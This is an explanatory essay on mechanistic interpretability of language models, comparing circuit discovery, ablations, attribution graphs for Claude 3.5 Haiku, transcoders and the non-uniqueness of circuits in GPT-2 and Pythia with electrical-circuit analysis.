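Compensation also happens in simple linear circuits. Suppose a source supplies a fixed current of 2 amperes to two equal resistors in parallel, so each carries 1 ampere. If one resistor is removed, the other carries all 2 amperes. If the source supplies a fixed voltage instead, the remaining resistor still carries 1 ampere.

So compensation alone doesn't distinguish neural networks from electrical circuits. In both, removing one part can change what distant parts do, even though each remaining part follows the same local laws. A backup head applies the same weights as before, but its input from the residual stream has changed.

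Before removing a part, an engineer can calculate the new currents from the circuit diagram. Wang and colleagues had all of GPT-2's weights, but they discovered the backup heads by accident. A computer can work out exactly what a model will do without certain heads, but it does so by running the altered model, and the result covers only the heads removed and the prompts tested.

Ahmad and colleagues have narrowed this gap. They measured how closely a main neuron's output direction matched the weights through which each later part reads the residual stream. The closeness of the match predicted which parts would respond most strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. It did not predict whether a part would oppose or reinforce the signal, or exactly how much it would respond, whereas an engineer can calculate all of this for two resistors.

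### Why single removals mislead

If we judged each resistor by how much its removal changed the total current, we would conclude that neither matters, because the source still supplies 2 amperes. The same mistake is possible in a neural network. Suppose a main head adds p to a logit, where p is 1 on the current prompt and averages 0.5 across prompts, and a backup head adds ReLU(0.8 − 2p).

| Change | Main head | Backup | Total | Fall in total |
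|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Main head set to zero | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Main head set to its average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting the heads to zero one at a time has effects of 0 and 0.2, but setting both to zero has an effect of 1. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, where removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In the buffer example, the separate effects added up to more than the whole, so the effect of removing a part can understate or overstate its contribution.

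The backup in the table also looks identical to a head that never does anything, since both output zero and removing either has no effect. Gong and colleagues proved that a part's activation, gradient and individual removal effect in the intact model can all fail to distinguish the two. They instead compared each head's removal effect before and after removing the name movers. This method ranked a known backup above a head not known to be a backup 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

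But researchers first need to know which heads to remove. Testing every combination is impractical, since even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. The same problem arises with the MLP layers that Wang and colleagues left out. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of these later layers together left GPT-2 unable to do the task.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about finding circuits, because researchers only need to recognise that a part matters, and removing it usually has a visible effect even after partial repair. That is reasonable for the main heads, but it doesn't help researchers find a backup head that has no effect until the main heads are removed.

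### What replaces the missing part

The last row of the table shows that the measured effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. Setting the main head to zero lowers the total by 0.2, but setting it to its average lowers it by 0.5, because the average is high enough to keep the backup off. If the replacement were the head's output from another prompt, the result would vary with the prompt chosen.

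Electrical engineers face a similar choice when they remove a resistor, because leaving a gap has a different effect from putting a wire in its place. But they know which change they have made and can calculate the result. Ahmad and colleagues point out that replacing the output of part of a network with zeros, an average or values from another prompt removes different amounts of a signal on different prompts, and can even reverse it.

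Zero can be an especially unusual output for a head. Rushing and Nanda found that setting one last-layer head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even when the head had been helping, because the normalisation changed. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because later parts may rely on a head's usual output. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same template but three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name was repeated.

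*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) used the indirect-object circuit as a case study and found that faithfulness scores are also highly sensitive to these choices. For example, Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by replacing whole heads, so their score of 87% depends on the test as well as on the circuit.

The circuit's size depends on the faithfulness score researchers require. In the standard model tested in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automated search needed 512 connections to reach 70% faithfulness on the task, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%.

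Researchers still use the task as a benchmark. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that the circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 could describe it when asked, which makes the task a poor test of whether an AI system can discover a circuit for itself. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used the task to study why the circuit that a search finds can change when a few example sentences are swapped for equivalent ones. They repeated the search on random subsets of the examples and kept only the connections selected consistently. Across their language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate.

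## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku: a linear model of one prompt

Small-signal analysis lets electrical engineers apply the superposition theorem to a circuit with transistors, as long as the circuit stays close to one steady state, called its operating point. Interpretability researchers do something similar for language models when they build a linear description of what a model does on one prompt.

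Anthropic published two companion papers on this strategy in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company had released five months earlier.

### Two ways to draw a straight line

Suppose a transistor in an amplifier passes v² milliamperes when its control voltage is v volts above a threshold. At v = 2 it passes 4 milliamperes, and the current rises at 4 milliamperes per volt. Small-signal analysis uses only that slope. Two signals of 0.05 volts should then add 0.2 milliamperes each, or 0.4 together, but the true increase is 0.41. Engineers keep the signals small enough that the difference does not matter.

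Another way to get a straight line from v² is to write it as v × v and hold one factor at its operating-point value, 2, which gives 2v. Researchers do much the same thing when they freeze an attention pattern and let only the copied values vary.

| v | True current (v²) | Small-signal line (4v − 4) | Frozen factor (2v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.1 | 4.41 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
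| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The small-signal line is accurate for small changes but gives an absurd value at v = 0. Although the frozen line has only half the correct slope, it passes through the origin, so the whole output is attributed to the input, with no constant left over. Freezing is therefore attractive to researchers who want to divide an output among its causes, but it is worse for predicting the effect of a small change.

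### Replacing the neurons

Neurons are harder to handle than attention patterns. If a feature involves thousands of neurons, tracing its effect through an MLP layer means following thousands of nonlinearities. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) avoided this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* by training a transcoder, a wider network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input while using only a few of its units at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations at one place and so describes what a layer represents, a transcoder covers the computation from input to output. Researchers can therefore treat its units as features that stand in for the neurons.

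Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature activations, and ŷˡ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets inputs below a threshold to zero and leaves inputs above it unchanged. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises having many features active.

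Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanation because their features can write to several layers at once. Models often strengthen a signal in one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders represent each step as a separate feature. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

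The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the team reached an error of 11.5% with 10 million features. When the team replaced every MLP output in that smaller model with the transcoder's estimate, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

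### Making every edge a number to add

A replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore builds a "local replacement model" that matches the original exactly:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors. Hold them at those values.
2. Replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features.
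3. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. This difference is the error term, and it stays constant too.

The thresholds of the features are now the only nonlinearities. If feature s has activation aₛ, its direct effect on the input to a later feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where w adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into t sum to its input before the threshold. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs.

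Suppose that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from Texas features, 2 from "say a capital" features, 1 from Dallas features and 0.5 from error terms. The total is above the threshold, so the feature's activation is 6.5. Removing the Texas features leaves 3.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 6.5 to zero, even though the Texas features contributed only 3. The sum explains the activation on this prompt, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing an input.

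Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, the mathematics behind the small-signal line. The resemblance is only partial, because the local replacement model is guaranteed to match the original model when nothing changes, but not to have the right slope. Freezing a factor can make the slope wrong, and a constant error term corrects only the value.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. An algorithm removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The remaining graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

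### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both in the graph. Dallas features promote Texas features, and features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features. Texas and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". The graph also has a direct positive connection from Dallas to Austin.

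Because the graph describes the replacement model, the team tested it on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital", Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

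In the most convincing test, the researchers took California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. The only swaps that needed stronger activation were those where the substitute was not a US state. Arora and colleagues found similar groups in Llama's circuit of neurons for the same question.

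Some of the other confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed during their tests, so the effect of a direct edge is almost certain to appear when they change the feature at its start. The informative result is whether the later effects follow. The tests also use large changes. Setting features to zero was often not enough to alter an answer, and in a test on completing an acronym, reversing the sign of one feature had little effect until the team multiplied it by −5. An engineer would call a change of that size a large signal and would not expect a small-signal model to describe it. The team suspects that its interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

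### How quickly the predictions go wrong

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically, by removing each feature in turn across 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

In a stricter test, the team made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew over further layers, and the replacement predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately than their directions. The team suspects that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model,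 normalisation divides by a larger number when the residual stream is larger, which limits how far a change can grow. Larger transcoders predicted sizes less well, although they reconstructed activations more accurately.

Error terms cause a separate problem. They have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In a sample graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to nodes, weighted by the nodes' importance, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because a path with several steps can reach an error term at any of them. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the team couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

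Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These examples are enough to show that mechanisms like the Texas step exist, but not how typical they are.

### A graph holds for one prompt

Attention patterns, divisors, error terms and the set of active features all change with the prompt, so each prompt needs its own graph. Even features that seem general may not carry over to other prompts. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to make the problem worse by splitting a general feature into narrower ones.

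Some connections between features through the residual stream don't depend on the prompt. In principle these could form one wiring diagram for the whole model, but interference weights make most of it hard to read. The connections were easier to read when the team considered only features active on two-digit addition problems, or when it weighted each connection by how often the two features were active together.

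The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show that suppression. The researchers found it by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

Labels can also mislead, because features with similar examples can have different effects. A May 2026 note from Anthropic describes two features that are both active when a model says what colour grass is, and whose examples both concern green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red". Inhibiting the other didn't change this answer, because it mainly affects later features for colour codes. It changed the answer only when the researchers asked for the hexadecimal code for green. The researchers also tested whether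 another model could pick out the effective feature from small groups of lookalikes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 using examples of what activates each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the features' outputs and later connections, which is still closer to guessing than to a perfect score.

### Explaining where a head attends

Freezing attention hides some computations completely, including induction. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that name. The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows only that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B.

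Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score before softmax expands into a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (v_fᵀ QᵀK v_g) + terms for biases and errors

Here f runs over features at the attending position, g over features at the position it might attend to, and v is a feature's direction. In the example, features at the second "Aunt" matched features on "Sally" that represent names in general and the names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, the model guessed other typical names for aunts. The team could get the same effect with fewer than half as many heads by freezing the attention of all the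 others, which suggests that some of those had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

The multiple-choice case depended on "correct answer" features, and moving them to another option changed the model's choice. More surprisingly, when Haiku was asked whether bananas are yellow, the team found no sign that it first recalled a banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it did not.

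This extension makes the graphs less simple than the originals. Tracing long chains of heads is impractical, so Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. As a result, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues had also tried multitoken transcoders, which Anthropic developed to replace attention layers with features, but the errors accumulated from layer to layer. The number of feature pairs grows quickly, since 200 active features at each of two positions make 40,000 pairs for every head. The sum accounts only for a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

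Other researchers have looked for a smaller set of terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates a few directions in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, including some for categories of things, and calculates how much each adds to the attention score. A head's behavior on one prompt may still be a poor guide to its general role. Anthropic built a tool called HeadVis in 2026 partly because heads can behave quite differently on broad text than on a narrow dataset.

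### When the transcoder computes the answer differently

A transcoder can also match a network's output while using a different mechanism. Anthropic showed this with a toy model that computes absolute values with two ReLU neurons per input, like the network described earlier. If one list of inputs appears very often in the training data, a transcoder can use fewer active features by detecting that list and outputting all of its absolute values at once.

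Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a computation by skipping its intermediate steps. Suppose a network turns A into B in one layer and B into C in the next. A faithful description needs a feature for A and a feature for B. But a cross-layer feature for A can write B at the first layer and C at the second, reproducing both outputs. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it needs one active feature instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates the effect in a small network whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented a computation with several steps as a sum of single steps.

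Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a version of this. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through the layers, but the cross-layer graph didn't show this reinforcement. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin could therefore be a shortcut in Haiku or one that the transcoder introduced. The swap to California supports the path through Texas but doesn't show where the direct edge comes from.

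Several other groups have built attribution graphs for open models and, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, reproduced many of the original findings. One replication found a messier circuit than earlier researchers had found with a different method. They had identified neurons in GPT-2 small that complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by favouring later years over earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model, with 59% token accuracy. It found features that favour large numbers, but the most influential one promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. The Goodfire team chose its features from a single prompt and thinks averaging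 over several might give a cleaner circuit.

### Credit that adds up by design

Arora and colleagues scored neurons without a transcoder. They froze attention patterns and normalisation divisors as before, and also froze part of each neuron's activation function, SiLU. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, and they held that number at its value on the current input.

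A gated neuron still multiplies two varying quantities, p × q. The usual way to assign credit is to multiply each input by the output's slope with respect to it. This gives each input a credit of p × q, so the credits total twice the output. Arora and colleagues correct this with the half rule, which divides the slope by two at every multiplication. In the earlier example, "capital" opened a neuron's gate and "Dallas" supplied the other factor, producing an activation of about 5.3. The half rule gives each word a credit of about 2.65 instead of 5.3. It also reduces the slope of the transistor's v × v from 4 to 2, which is the frozen line in the table.

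These rules keep the total credit the same from layer to layer as it passes back through the network. The idea comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods first used to trace an image classifier's decision back to individual pixels. In these methods, each neuron passes back exactly as much credit, or relevance, as it received, which researchers in the field have compared to Kirchhoff's current law.

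But the current law describes something that happens in the wire and that an engineer can check with an ammeter, whereas relevance is conserved because the researchers chose rules that conserve it. The network doesn't divide a neuron's output among the parts that take it as input, and no measurement would give the figure of 2.65. A rule that split the credit 70 to 30 would also conserve the total.

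Conservation prevents double counting, and the scores are useful in practice. The roughly 200 neurons selected by these scores were enough for subject-verb agreement when Arora and colleagues tested them in the unmodified model. That test supports the choice of neurons but doesn't show that each neuron's share is right.

### Zero slopes and linear regions

Credit based on slopes can miss a cause altogether. Consider

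y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

When each input is either 0 or 1, this is an OR gate.

| a | b | 1 − a − b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With both inputs on, the ReLU is well below its threshold, so a small change to either input has no effect. Both slopes are therefore zero, and a and b get no credit, while the constant 1 gets all of it. Removing one input also has no effect, but removing both takes y from 1 to 0. Similarly, when an amplifier is driven to its maximum output, its small-signal model correctly predicts that small changes in the input won't change the output.

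One remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the slope over a path instead of taking it at one point. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, each slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets a credit of 0.5 and the total is right. Although this solves the toy problem, Arora and colleagues found that in Llama it nearly always produced worse circuits than their own method, even with ten steps along the path.

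The example also shows how ReLU differs from the transistor, whose straight line was exact only at the operating point. Here, y equals exactly a + b when a + b is less than 1, and exactly 1 otherwise. The linear description at a = b = 1 is therefore y = 1, which has no error until a + b drops below 1. Below that, the description is wrong because y falls with a + b.

Black, Sharkey and colleagues describe larger ReLU networks in the same way and call their approach the polytope lens. The neurons' thresholds divide the space of inputs into flat-sided regions, and within each region the network computes fixed weighted sums of its inputs plus constants. Crossing a boundary between regions switches one neuron on or off. Networks with softmax or smooth activation functions, including most language models, have no exactly linear regions, though their behaviour can change in a similar way.

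Neighbouring regions differ by only one neuron, so crossing one boundary often changes little. Black and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 small that kept roughly the same meaning across many regions. But a large intervention can cross many boundaries. When the team scaled up an image classifier's internal activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network eventually classified it as a cheetah. Setting a feature to −5 times its normal value is a similar change. Researchers can record which neurons switch during such a test only by running the altered network, which already gives them the result they would have used the linear model to predict.

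## Several circuits for one behaviour, and the argument over decomposability

A circuit board has one wiring diagram, and so does a trained network, in the sense that its weights specify every connection. Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean a small subset of those connections. More than one subset can explain the same behaviour, even in a network with four hidden neurons, although researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour.

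### Six circuits in four neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and must compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Its hidden neurons are

n₁ = ReLU(a + b), n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), n₃ = ReLU(a − b), n₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The output is n₁/2 − n₂ + n₃/2 + n₄/2, and any value above 0.25 counts as a 1.

| a | b | From n₁ and n₂ | From n₃ and n₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
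| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of neurons, n₁ and n₂, computes "at least one input, but not both", and the second pair computes "a without b, or b without a". Each pair gives the right answers on its own, as do four larger selections, so six of the fifteen possible selections of hidden neurons work. A researcher who found only the first pair would measure perfect faithfulness and conclude that the network uses the first rule, even though each pair supplies half of every positive answer.

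Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They ran each of its subgraphs as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing which of its activations count as 0 and which as 1. Often more than one choice works. The neuron n₁ above, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2, looks like OR if the cut-off is below 1 and like AND if it is above 1. Each reading had to fit the neurons feeding into it, but the circuits still had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in all.

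The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons whose values matched its intermediate steps, even after the team swapped in values from other inputs. It tried two algorithms for XOR. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

In further networks trained on single logic gates, as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts are too low because the team skipped the densest circuits.

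Many of these circuits may be trivial variations, such as n₁ and n₂ with n₃ added. Keeping only circuits that fail if any neuron is removed would still leave two of the six in the example. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their networks either. A better objection is that these networks have far more neurons than their tasks need. When the team trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. It is hard to say how far the number would fall in a language model, which has many more tasks but also many more neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

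Electrical engineers face a version of this problem, since infinitely many circuits behave alike at two terminals, but they can open the box and see which circuit is inside. Researchers can already see every weight in the XOR network, and no further measurement would show that n₁ and n₂ are its real circuit. They lack a reason to group its parts in one way rather than another. They can describe every neuron in a network of four, but in a network of millions they have to choose a grouping.

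### Two circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They used an algorithm to find a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for choosing the same connections. With either set, the model scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. One set had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500. They shared 96, which is 4.1% of the connections that appear in at least one set. The team calls this close to chance, although two random selections of those sizes would share only about 46.

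On eight other benchmarks, the overlap between pairs of circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11%. Twenty searches on the indirect-object task found circuits with only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for one task. They distinguish these mechanisms from backup heads, which take over after damage, because they think all the mechanisms are at work in the undamaged model.

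Their own removal test makes that conclusion doubtful. When they deleted the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. In the XOR network, by contrast, deleting one pair leaves the other working. In GPT-2, either the 96 connections the sets share are essential, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Neither possibility fits well with two independent mechanisms running side by side.

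The 11 connections common to all twenty searches did the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves. The team reduced them to three that still reached 86.7%. Without those three, the search could not find a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task, though it could when the team separated the sentences by the order of the two names.

The three connections form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. That head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logits of names they attend to. In the three-connection circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. This is probably how such a small circuit gets the right answer. In the full model, the same head attends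 selectively and lowers the logit of the right name. If this explanation is correct, a circuit can do a task in isolation by a method that the model does not use.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the model's preference for a name is roughly a sum of contributions from its connections, many selections of connections will have nearly the same total. Suppose 20 connections each contribute between 0 and 1. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and every total lies between 0 and 10. If we sort the totals into 1,000 bins of width 0.01, the average bin holds about 185 selections. Additivity makes it easy to state what each source contributes in an electrical circuit, but here it increases the number of circuits that pass the test. The argument shows that many selections can give the same answer, but not that each is a mechanism.

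### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, although Jingcheng Niu worked on both papers. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words by copying, as induction heads do. The team built one version of the task for each of four word-frequency ranges, plus a control with words from all four. They searched for a circuit three times in each condition for each model, which produced 75 circuits.

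In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches for the same condition. But circuits worked about equally well on the data from another search, with accuracies between 99 and 101.7% of the original. Some connections appeared in only one condition, but adding them to the connections shared by every condition helped the other frequency ranges 81 to 97% as much as the range they came from. These connections therefore may not mean that rare words have their own mechanism.

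The circuits also shared a core. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. The core common to all five conditions was rich in previous-token heads and, in the larger models, also in induction heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization" and think the search algorithm picks one of several interchangeable sets of connections each time.

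To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. Circuits for one rule did not help with the other, but those rules give different answers. The two pairs of XOR neurons follow different rules that give the same answers, so each would pass every transfer test designed for the other. Successful transfer therefore shows that two circuits do the same job, but not that they do it in the same way. The shared copying heads are better evidence for a single mechanism. The team says its results fit a model with several independent pathways but do not establish that one exists.

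The two papers agree that one discovered circuit should not be treated as the only explanation. They disagree partly because Chen and colleagues deliberately made their circuits differ from one another and set the rest of the model to zero, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues did neither in their main tests. The rest of the disagreement depends on the level of description. The copying task has many circuits if a circuit is a list of connections, but it may have only one if a circuit is described as "a previous-token head feeds an induction head".

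But coarser descriptions can hide real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who found that the same heads in the indirect-object task can carry different signals for different sentence templates. They also found that testing whole components instead of individual connections can make a circuit look better than it is. Keeping every outgoing connection of the shared core's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

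When two parallel wires join the same two nodes on a circuit board, cutting just one changes nothing, and a procedure that removed unnecessary wires would keep whichever it tested last. An engineer counts the wires as one connection because they join the same nodes. Researchers have no equally clear rule for when two routes through a neural network count as one.

### Which parts recur, and which belong to one task

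For "the circuit for addition" to mean much, the same parts should be involved from one sum to the next, and they should matter more for addition than for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both requirements in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest scores for influence on the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units, and once with neurons.

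| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger units recurred but were not specific to a task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. Similarly, removing a radio's power supply silences every station, but the power supply doesn't explain how the radio tunes to one of them. Removing a task's neuron circuit mostly damaged that task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were as specific as neurons but only slightly more consistent.

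The model may use the same method each time despite the low figure for neurons. A neuron for Texas should be active in a question about Dallas and inactive in one about Oakland. Different neurons might carry out the same step, such as finding the state, for different cities. Arora and colleagues had to sort neurons into groups by hand to see steps like this, and Li and Subramani's measure cannot detect them.

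The scoring method also mattered a great deal. Li and Subramani used a second method to find circuits of heads and MLP layers. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had on average only 23% of their combined components in common, less than the 56% shared by the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

### A stable answer need not be the only one

Anani and colleagues offer a partial remedy for unstable searches, since they keep only the parts that repeated searches agree on. Their method also comes with a guarantee. In their main tests on images, each search left out each example with a probability of 60%, and a part needed more than 95% of the votes. If someone changes one example, 60% of the searches never see it. The part's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 40 points, to 55%, which is still a majority. Changing two examples could move it by 64 points, so the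 guarantee covers only one change. More generally, if p is the probability of leaving out an example and τ is the required share of votes, the number of changes covered is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With larger sets of examples, the team could leave out more of them each time and cover up to 59 changes.

Anani and colleagues describe what survives as an "invariant core" that better captures the concept, but the guarantee is only that the same procedure will return the same parts after small changes to the examples. Other circuits may still exist. Suppose a search tries to remove n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ from the XOR network, in that order, and keeps any neuron the network still needs. It will return n₃ and n₄ every time, which is a stable result but leaves out half of what the network does.

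### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even if a best circuit exists, it may take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an MLP contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers, and finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still.

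A more modest goal, finding a working circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose, is easy to meet. A researcher removes neurons from the full network one at a time until the answer changes, then restores the last one removed. For the input a = 1, b = 0, removing n₁ and n₂ from the XOR network leaves the answer unchanged, but then removing n₃ changes it. The procedure therefore returns n₃ and n₄, although n₄ is zero on this input and contributes nothing. Removing the neurons in the reverse order returns n₁ alone.

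Adolfi and colleagues think that common search algorithms succeed mainly at this easier task, which would explain why the resulting circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which one popular algorithm visited attention heads, it returned substantially different circuits.

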